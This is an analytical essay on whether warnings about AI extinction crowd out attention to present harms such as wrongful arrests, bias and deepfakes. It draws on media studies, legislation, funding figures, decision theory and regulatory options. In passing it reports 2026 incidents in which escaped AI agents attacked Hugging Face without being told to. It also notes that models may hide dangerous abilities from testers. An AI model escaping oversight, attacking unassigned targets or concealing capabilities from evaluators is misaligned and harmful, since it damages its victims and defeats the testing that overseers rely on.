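| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election lies | 50.6% |
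| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

(An article can count towards more than one type.)

Societal risks got the most coverage in every region, from 43.0% of articles in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa. The share of articles on existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and lowest in Africa. In North America, 50.9% of articles covered societal risks and 6.7% covered existential risks.

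The "societal" category isn't limited to present harms, since many of its articles predicted job losses that hadn't happened. GPT-4o's labeling was also mediocre. When the researchers compared its labels with their own on 1,060 examples, about 15% were plainly wrong, and they dropped the categories in which it missed too many cases. Paywalls and dead links kept out nearly three-quarters of the articles they wanted. These problems could easily shift the existential share by a few percentage points, but they are unlikely to account for a sevenfold gap.

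*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team's second study, covers 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' much better this time, but none of the seven categories is for extinction alone. The closest category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", accounted for 20.0% of American articles, compared with 37.3% for socioeconomic and environmental harms. It includes both human extinction and chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Right-leaning American outlets wrote more about extinction and left-leaning ones more about such chatbots, so the share for extinction alone must be well below 20%.

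Both studies give averages for almost three years, so they can't show whether stories about present harms became rarer when extinction was in the news. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares coverage on 18 popular news sites in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The share of AI articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because the sites were also publishing over six times as many articles about AI, this implies a rise from about 50 such articles a month to nearly 380. Fraud and abuse accounted for much of the increase, and vague threats from AI also took up a larger share. Both kinds of worry were therefore growing at the same time, but the data end in May 2023, when the most prominent warnings about extinction had only just begun.

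None of these studies covers the surge of autumn 2026, nor do two published this year. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, but only up to 2024. The articles in Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, end in September 2024. Piper and Pearman found that North American coverage of AI draws more cautionary lessons than coverage in China, India or the Middle East. But this is mostly because North American news is more negative in general. By their estimate, 33% of its articles about AI were negative in tone, compared with 41% of its articles on other subjects.

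The September surge may have depended on present harms. Jacob Coxon's resignation turned the odds of extinction into "a gut-level question", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Fortune (2026) argues that Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 warning spread less because there was no public backlash for it to build on. By 2026, people were already angry about data centres. This explanation is only a journalist's theory, but it is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

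### Laws on both kinds of harm

Legislatures have passed laws on both future risks and present harms. The table lists some that passed or took effect after the start of 2025. It leaves out the bills to ban superintelligence because none has become law.

| Place | Present harms | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| California | Laws on companion chatbots, sexual deepfakes and police reports written with AI | A law that makes frontier developers publish safety plans |
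| European Union | Bans on social scoring and several other uses | Duties for companies that make the most capable models |
| United Kingdom | A new crime of creating sexual deepfakes of adults without consent | None |

California's record is evidence against the idea that future risks have displaced laws on present harms. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on frontier developers in September 2025, and two weeks later he signed one that requires companion chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. He vetoed two other bills on present harms that autumn. One would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people, and the other would have kept children from using many companion chatbots. He objected that both were too broad, a reason unrelated to extinction risk. His vetoes can't show whether there were other bills that legislators didn't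 have time to write.

Britain has a law against one present harm of AI but none on frontier AI, which is the opposite of what critics fear. Parliament approved the deepfake offence in 2025, and ministers rushed it into force early in 2026 after Grok began making deepfakes on X that showed women undressed.

The best case that future risks have displaced laws comes from the European Union. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, writes that until 2023 policymakers used "AI risks" to mean proven risks such as discrimination. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

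Some of what followed fits his account. The Act's duties for the most capable models took effect on schedule in August 2025, while protections against present harms stalled. Three months later the Commission proposed delaying its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, by up to 16 months. Earlier that year it had announced that it would drop a proposed law to help people harmed by AI to sue.

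But the timing doesn't fit fear of extinction as the cause. Negotiators finished the Act in late 2023, when that fear was most prominent, and they kept most of its rules on present harms and added others, including a ban on software that reads workers' emotions. The Commission proposed the delay two years later, when it was worried about Europe's economy and technical standards were running late. Kayser-Bril is also wrong that US government documents from 2016 ignored the larger danger. A White House report from October 2016 described machines that might leave humans "extinct at worst", though it concluded that such concerns should have little effect on current policy.

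Someone could still argue that the warnings helped companies look responsible and so made the later retreat easier. Kayser-Bril admits that a secret plan is unlikely. He thinks executives saw that the story worked, but he doesn't test whether it did.

### Why did Britain's institute drop bias?

Britain has the clearest example of an official body dropping its work on a present harm. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", The Independent reports. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

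Ministers denied that much had changed. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", which is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned".

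Fear of extinction is a poor explanation for the change. The institute's new priorities were weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child abuse. Those are present harms, so the government was partly shifting its attention from one present harm to others. Kyle did mention risks from the models themselves, but only near the end of his statement. Public talk of extinction was also fading at the time. By March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) treated its disappearance as a puzzle.

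Other motives for renaming Britain's AI Safety Institute are easier to find. Three days before the announcement, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Britain then joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* presents the refusal and the renaming as hints that Britain wanted growth without much regulation. Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) reports that the renaming came with a deal to explore using Anthropic's models in public services. AI Now saw the institute's plan to work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards defence.

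A month later, WIRED reported that officials in Washington had similarly told research partners of the American AI Safety Institute to stop using the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness". It would be strange for the same officials to drop both if concern about safety had been displacing concern about fairness.

Critics have a better argument about where the government moved its work on bias. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other work, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government launched that competition in 2023 with up to £400,000, while the institute's budget for 2025–26 was £66 million. The department also does other work on trustworthy AI, so the full gap is smaller than the difference between those figures, but it is surely still large. Work on bias might not have got more money without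 the institute, though, because ministers created the institute during the alarm about AI in 2023 and might otherwise have created nothing.

### Who pays for what?

Nobody publishes reliable totals for spending on either kind of risk. The best figures cover particular funders, and each has a problem.

| Funder | Purpose | Amount | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten American foundations, through Humanity AI | Making AI serve people, including in work, education and democracy | $500 million over five years from 2025 | It is a pledge, and much of it may go to things other than present harms |
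| Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving | Mainly catastrophic risks from AI | Roughly $50 million in 2023 | Outside estimates differ, and giving has probably grown since |
| British government | AI Security Institute | £240 million over four years to 2030 | The work covers crime as well as loss of control |

If the foundations keep their promise, they will spend about $100 million a year, twice what the largest funder of work on catastrophic risk gave in 2023. These figures are too incomplete to tell whether present harms receive more money overall. They cover different years and leave out smaller donors, and AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety.

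Work on AI's future risks and work on its present harms mostly have different donors. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have long funded civil rights work and now support research on AI's present harms. Coefficient Giving funds work on future risks, and its other main causes include malaria and farm animal welfare. If its donors stopped worrying about extinction, their money would be more likely to go to mosquito nets than to preventing wrongful arrests.

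Governments spend far more on promoting AI than on addressing its dangers. DSIT, Kyle's former department, plans to cut the institute's budget from £66 million to £60 million a year and hold it there until 2030. According to the UK government, Britain's main public research funder will put £1.6 billion into AI over the same four years, nearly seven times the institute's budget for that period. Someone who wants more money for victims of benefit errors might do better to seek it from that research funding than from the institute.

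Some of the newest funding is hard to classify as addressing either present harms or future risks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a large package on 24 October. Of the £621 million it itemised, £415 million will go to four security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That includes £70 million for a centre on software vulnerabilities. Criminals already exploit such flaws to attack hospitals, and a rogue AI agent could use the same ones.

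The sharpest recent loss for research on AI's present harms was in the United States. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, began cancelling grants that it associated with diversity programmes or misinformation. Bias and misinformation are two of the main subjects of research on present harms. The Trump administration made these cuts because it objected to the subjects themselves.

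Universities rarely separate work on future risks from work on present harms in their accounts, and many projects address both. A method that makes a model refuse harmful requests, for example, could prevent a sexual deepfake or a bioweapon. The writer Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety. There seems to be no similar count of researchers on present harms, who are spread across law, medicine, sociology and computer science.

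### An early check, brought up to date

Erich Grunewald's 2023 review was the first serious attempt to test the distraction argument with data. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people who worry about extinction. He looked at five indicators, four of which can be updated.

| Indicator | What he found in 2023 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and jobs | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
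| Google searches | Searches about extinction had no clear effect on most topics related to present harms | Searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 with news of suicides linked to chatbots |
| Followers on Twitter | Critics who focus on present harms gained followers faster | Many academics have left the site, so the measure is worth less |
| Funding | Ten foundations promised more than $200 million | Ten foundations, including several of the same ones, promised $500 million |

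The fifth was a comparison with environmental campaigning, which he found less reassuring than people assume. Campaigners who protect birds and fish sometimes complain that climate change gets all the attention.

Trump's cancellation of Biden's order is awkward for both sides. The order combined protections against present harms with reporting rules for the largest models. It was Grunewald's best evidence that one law could address both concerns, but combining them also meant that a single cancellation removed both sets of provisions.

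Grunewald's search data also showed one possible sign of displacement. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), searches about copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. But searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by the same amount. He considered this weak evidence because the calculation assumes that no hidden cause affects both kinds of search. He also came to think that arguing about displacement was a poor use of time, and that people should instead debate how large the risks are.

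### What would have happened otherwise?

Nearly all these totals have risen since 2022, for both extinction risk and present harms. The distraction argument could still be right, because the boom that followed ChatGPT could have raised the totals for present harms even if concern about extinction held them down considerably. Nobody knows, for instance, what the ten foundations would have promised if Hinton had stayed at Google.

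No country has had the AI boom without the warnings about future risks, so researchers have no exact comparison case. They could find a closer one than they have so far.

The easiest study would extend the coding of news articles to the end of 2026 and count them by week. Talk of extinction rose in spring 2023, faded, and surged again in September 2026. If it displaces coverage of present harms, stories about wrongful arrests and deepfakes should fall below their usual trend during both surges and recover in between. The researchers would have to allow for other events, since a scandal like Grok's can produce hundreds of stories in a week.

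A randomised trial would be more convincing. Researchers could offer technology committee members in 25 randomly chosen American states an accurate briefing on extinction risk, and those in the other 25 a briefing on something unrelated, such as road repairs. If the distraction argument is right, the first group should spend less time on present harms than the second. Experiments on real legislators are possible. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen members of New Mexico's legislature the results of a poll of their constituents, and those members were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

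Fifty states is a small sample, though. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, an average of two per state across all 50. If the number typically varied between states by about three, the trial would usually miss any effect smaller than about 1.7 measures per state, nearly as many as the average state adopted. Researchers would do better to count bills introduced and hours of hearings, which are much more numerous than new laws. They could also run the trial in several hundred city councils, many of which oversee police departments that use face recognition. With that many councils, a third group could hear about present harms instead, to test whether hearing about them displaces concern about extinction.

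## Must a society choose between the two concerns?

Even if fear of extinction has taken little away from work on present harms, a government with a spare million pounds still has to decide where to spend it. It may have to weigh a harm that is certain against a disaster that may never happen.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Price (2024), a Cambridge philosopher, argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals already follow this rule. Emergency departments treat many people as possible heart attack patients, although most turn out to be fine, because missing a real case could kill someone.

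Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Cold weather had made rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned six months earlier of a catastrophe, and on the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. One NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but NASA engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the real figure was about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster.

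With seven lives at stake, a 1% chance that the seals would fail was reason enough to wait. For a technology that could kill everyone, Price suggests that the risk should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million.

An obvious worry is that this rule would forbid everything, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to use magic to kill trillions of people unless you give him your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but multiplying even a tiny probability by enough victims seems to show that you should pay. Price answers that decision-makers should rely on people with expertise, which the mugger lacks, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

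The second answer is better. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would be 1 in 20,000, still 500 times Price's limit. Relying on experts is harder because leading AI scientists disagree about machines that don't exist yet, whereas the Thiokol engineers were judging a part they knew well. Price thinks this disagreement is itself a reason for caution, since anyone who dismisses the danger has to be extremely sure.

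Price's rule covers which dangers deserve attention, but not what to do about them. Thiokol's engineers only wanted to wait for warmer weather, which would have done NASA very little harm. A long ban on AI research could do far more harm, and the people enforcing it might become tyrants whom nobody could remove, a danger that also deserves attention under Price's rule.

### Fifty lives or one chance in a million

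Suppose a government can afford one of two projects. The first would replace faulty hospital software and certainly prevent 50 deaths. The second would lower the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by one in a million. On average, the second would save 8,000 lives, 160 times as many as the first.

But no one can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction. The table shows how the comparison changes if the officials have overestimated the second project's effect.

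| Actual fall in the chance of extinction | Lives saved on average | Better project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | AI safety |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | AI safety |
| 1 in 160 million | 50 | Equal |
| 1 in a billion (a thousandfold overestimate) | 8 | Hospital software |

The choice depends on how much the money can change, and only indirectly on the size of the danger. A government that puts the chance of extinction at 20% should still fix the hospital software if nothing it could fund would lower that chance. Even at 0.1%, it should choose the safety project if that would remove a thousandth of the risk, because the chance of extinction would then fall by one in a million.

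The safety project could also backfire, for example by helping a company build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose it would either lower or raise the risk of extinction by one in a million. With a 60% chance of helping, it would still save 1,600 lives on average, but with a 50.05% chance it would save only 8. Someone who doubts that safety research helps at all therefore has a better objection than someone who merely thinks extinction is unlikely.

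Governments rarely have to put all their money into one project. The first few checks on hospital software probably cost little and save many lives, while the hundredth may achieve almost nothing. The same is true of safety research. A government that wanted to save the most lives would usually fund the best projects of both kinds, though it might spend far more on one kind.

### What the sums leave out

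These calculations include the number of lives at stake but not who put them in danger. If the government owned the faulty software, it would owe those 50 patients a remedy. Similarly, a driver who knocks down a cyclist can't give the cyclist's compensation to a malaria charity, even if the charity would do more good with it.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe a related complaint they call "deferred justice". Critics fear that fair treatment for marginalised people will have to wait until the world has dealt with speculative dangers. That wait could be endless, because someone can always imagine another disaster that would harm everyone on Earth.

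This objection is strong when a government or company is causing the harm. It is weaker against a charity that has wronged nobody and wants to help as many people as it can. The objection also suggests one way to avoid the choice, which is to make those who cause present harms pay for them, so that the victims don't have to compete with safety research for public money.

### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

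Several researchers have tried to reconcile the two sides. In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, Baum (2018) urged what he called "presentists" and "futurists" to stop debating each other and look for projects that would benefit both. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the split a mistake. They argued that people who fear future machines should care about today's policies, which could greatly affect what happens later, and that people who work on privacy or bias could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

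Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow an idea from constitutional law called an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters came from different religions and political systems. They were able to agree on a list of rights even though they would never have agreed on where rights come from. Charlotte Stix had seen a lot of this kind of bargaining as coordinator of the European expert group on which Thomas Metzinger sat.

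Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a dispute won't end soon and action is urgent. They suggest four subjects: publishing research that people could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. Two people could vote for the same bill against AI disinformation, one because they want fair elections next year and the other because they want the public to still be able to tell truth from lies when a far more powerful system arrives.

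They also admit that such an agreement can collapse when circumstances change, or end a debate that would have produced a better policy. The worst outcome is agreement on a principle too vague to matter, such as that developers should be responsible. They prefer a certification scheme that specifies the tests a product must pass.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a small test of this idea. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together. They disagree sharply about the long run, but they all want independent audits, detailed safety reports and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and oppose letting current AI control critical systems such as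 nuclear weapons.

Some of their shared forecasts look worse now. They expected that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already seems too cautious after AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in September 2026. The policies they agreed on are just as useful, because none of them depended on that forecast.

Some critics of the people who fear extinction are harsher than Narayanan and Kapoor. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, hope to include more of these critics by using ordinary risk management. Both sides would place each danger on a grid according to its likelihood and impact. In a tentative version of this grid, biased decisions are extremely likely but do less damage than extinction, while runaway AI is unlikely but could do the most damage. An organisation can then tolerate a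 risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. A police department could treat the risk of wrongful arrests by requiring other evidence besides a face-recognition match, or terminate the activity by giving up the software. Insurance can transfer many risks but not extinction, because no insurer would survive it.

Sætra and Danaher concede that some critics would refuse to take part. Emily Bender has said that people who talk about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and Timnit Gebru links their ideas to eugenics. Such critics think that even putting extinction on the grid gives it respectability it doesn't deserve. A government also can't use a grid to decide where its next million pounds would do the most good, because the grid shows how bad each danger is but not how much anyone can do about it.

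Researchers on the two sides seldom work together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics, which mostly deals with present harms. They had an AI model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. 95.4% of the papers scored low on both measures. Only 59 did both well, while 32 mainly confronted the other side. Fewer than 2% of ethics papers were confrontational, but that was more than four times the rate among safety papers.

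At first, the model's scores matched the researchers' own only modestly, and the researchers revised some of theirs after reading its explanations. They also call the 95.4% "disengagement", which sounds worse than it is, because someone who writes about noisy sensor data has no particular reason to discuss racial bias.

Roytburg and Miller studied collaborations in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% stayed within one camp. But about half of the authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both camps, so the camps are not completely closed.

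### Can ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that extinction and everyday harms are separate problems. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe happens suddenly, as when a superintelligence seizes control. An accumulative one builds up from many smaller disruptions that weaken societies until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

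Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, without any machine deciding to destroy humanity.

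If Kasirzadeh is right, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to fight deepfakes. The two routes to extinction, superintelligence and accumulating harms, need different kinds of regulation. She would use central, international controls against superintelligence, much like those on nuclear weapons. She wants many regulators to guard against accumulating harms by watching their own industries and sharing what they find, as financial regulators do to spot dangers to the whole banking system.

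Civilisations have collapsed before, though, and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But that shows only that a crisis can spread quickly. The world recovered from Covid-19, and her argument depends on a collapse being permanent. Her scenario is a thought experiment, and she doesn't estimate how likely it is. It also goes beyond today's harms, since it is set in 2040 and includes AI-designed pathogens and networks of hacked devices that can act on their own.

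Only some present harms seem likely to accumulate in this way. Disinformation could weaken a whole country's response to an emergency, but the five months Angela Lipps spent in jail probably didn't make the collapse of civilisation any more likely. She still deserved help. If campaigners justify work on present harms by linking it to extinction, victims like her may become the lowest priority.

### Would fixing human error be enough?

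The argument from human frailty, which some sceptics apply to this year's incidents, offers another way to avoid choosing. Swoboda and colleagues set out its steps roughly as follows:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people are careless, ignorant or malicious.
2. So people can reduce the threat by reducing those faults.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

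The faults can lie in how people design, use or regulate a system. The Fargo detectives who arrested Lipps erred in how they used one. Better training and supervision might prevent many such errors, and similar practices would make AI laboratories safer. This part of the argument is right, and it gives people on both sides a good reason to support the same reforms.

But the last step doesn't follow. A good reason to do one thing doesn't make another unnecessary. A hospital that trains its staff to wash their hands, for example, still needs someone to study new infections. The first step is doubtful too. Several research teams could each publish something harmless on its own, without anyone realizing that the results are dangerous when combined. A defender of the argument could call this a human fault too, but the term would then have to cover every accident.

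People may also be unable to correct their faults well enough. After the incidents of July 2026, evaluators could close the internet connections they had left open. But customers want agents that can use the internet, so someone also has to find out how to make agents behave well online.

### Six rules, tested on both concerns

Whether the two concerns conflict depends on the rule. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that the concerns mostly reinforce each other. Legislators can amend laws against present harms when new dangers appear, and fear of catastrophe can win support from people who don't usually care much about discrimination or privacy. Their argument works well for the first three rules below but less well for the rest.

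| Rule | Effect on present harms | Effect on the danger from strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Compensates victims who can show who hurt them | Encourages some care, but nobody could pay for extinction |
| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns of error, if users of AI must report too | Reveals near misses |
| Outside testing | Can find bias and unsafe advice | Can find dangerous abilities, unless models hide them |
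| Restrictions on open weights | Hinder some abuse, but also independent research | Let developers withdraw a dangerous model |
| Licensing | Depends on the conditions of the licence | Could stop a dangerous project |
| A research ban | Does little for current victims and may delay improvements | Could gain time, if governments can enforce it |

**Liability** makes companies pay for the damage they cause. Tokson and colleagues expect it to encourage careful testing in general, but it becomes much weaker as the possible damage grows. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. If each life counts as $10 million, the average cost to humanity is $80 trillion. The company can lose only what it is worth, so the average cost to its shareholders is $1 billion. Liability is a good rule for both concerns, but it is far from enough to protect against extinction.

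**Incident reporting** conflicts least with either concern, though a badly drafted rule could address only one. California makes frontier developers report certain critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. That rule wouldn't cover an arrest like Lipps's, in which the police made the decisive mistake. To address both concerns, a rule would have to apply to police departments and benefit offices as well as AI companies.

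**Outside testing** can also help with both. Tokson and colleagues point out that red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can reveal abusive output as well as dangerous knowledge. But a tester who understands hacking may know nothing about hiring discrimination, and a government can drop bias from a testing body's work, as Britain did with its institute. Researchers have done little to join the two kinds of testing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that none of the 59 papers that best connected ethics and safety dealt with making models resistant to attack, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers.

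**Open model weights** divide people more sharply. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. Researchers can use open models to look for bias without a company's permission, and a small organisation like Te Hiku Media can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. But once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can take them back. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers mostly discuss open weights in terms of who is accountable, while safety papers concentrate on misuse.

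Even someone who cares only about present harms could reasonably support or oppose open models, since people also use open image generators to make sexual deepfakes. One compromise would be to leave smaller models open and require outside testing before a company published the weights of a frontier model. Testing would delay publication, but the company could never undo a dangerous release.

**Licensing** could serve both concerns if a licence required tests for discrimination as well as for dangerous abilities. A licence that applied only to the largest training runs would do nothing about face recognition. It could also hurt victims if companies used government approval as a defence in court, as medical device makers have. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally couldn't sue under state law over the safety of a device that had passed the federal government's strictest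 review. A law on AI licences should therefore state that approval doesn't protect a company from lawsuits.

The two concerns conflict most clearly over a research ban. A ban would not correct wrong benefit decisions, and a ban on more efficient algorithms would hurt the small organisations that Gebru supports, which most need cheap computing. It could also delay methods that make current systems more reliable or reduce their electricity use. But it could slow the growth of AI-assisted cyberattacks and give courts time to catch up. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone within ten years would accept the losses, while someone who thinks it is a fantasy would see only harm in the ban, and rewording the ban would not resolve their disagreement.

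### Is there still a line between present and future harm?

The Hugging Face break-in damaged a company, so it was a present harm. It was also the kind of event that people used to discuss as a future harm, because agents attacked a target nobody had told them to attack. Conversely, critics call bias a near-term problem, but a biased hiring program could still be rejecting people in 2050.

Stix and Maas recommend a more careful vocabulary from the researchers Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone. It has people ask four questions about a danger, rather than only whether it is near or far: how capable the AI has to be, when its effects occur, how certain they are and how extreme they are. A wrongful arrest requires only modest AI, happens now, is certain and affects few people. The break-in was just as immediate and certain, and also did limited damage, but it required very capable AI. A takeover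 by superintelligence would require even more capable AI, could happen only in the future, is uncertain and would be as extreme as possible.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give less priority to dangers they consider speculative. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to this, and the break-in strengthens that objection. In early 2026 a sceptic could have called a mass attack by escaped agents speculative, but by August METR was investigating one. A list of speculative dangers therefore needs frequent revision, even though many other speculations will never come true and nobody has observed anything close to extinction.

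A more durable distinction is between harms that people can put right and harms that they can't. Lipps is out of jail and can seek damages, though no court can give back the five months she lost. Hugging Face can repair its systems. With harms like these, a society can learn from the first cases, compensate the victims and improve its rules. After an extinction no one would be left to do this, so rules against it have to work in advance. A cyberattack on a hospital calls for both approaches, because the hospital can restore its records but can't bring back a patient who died while the records were missing.
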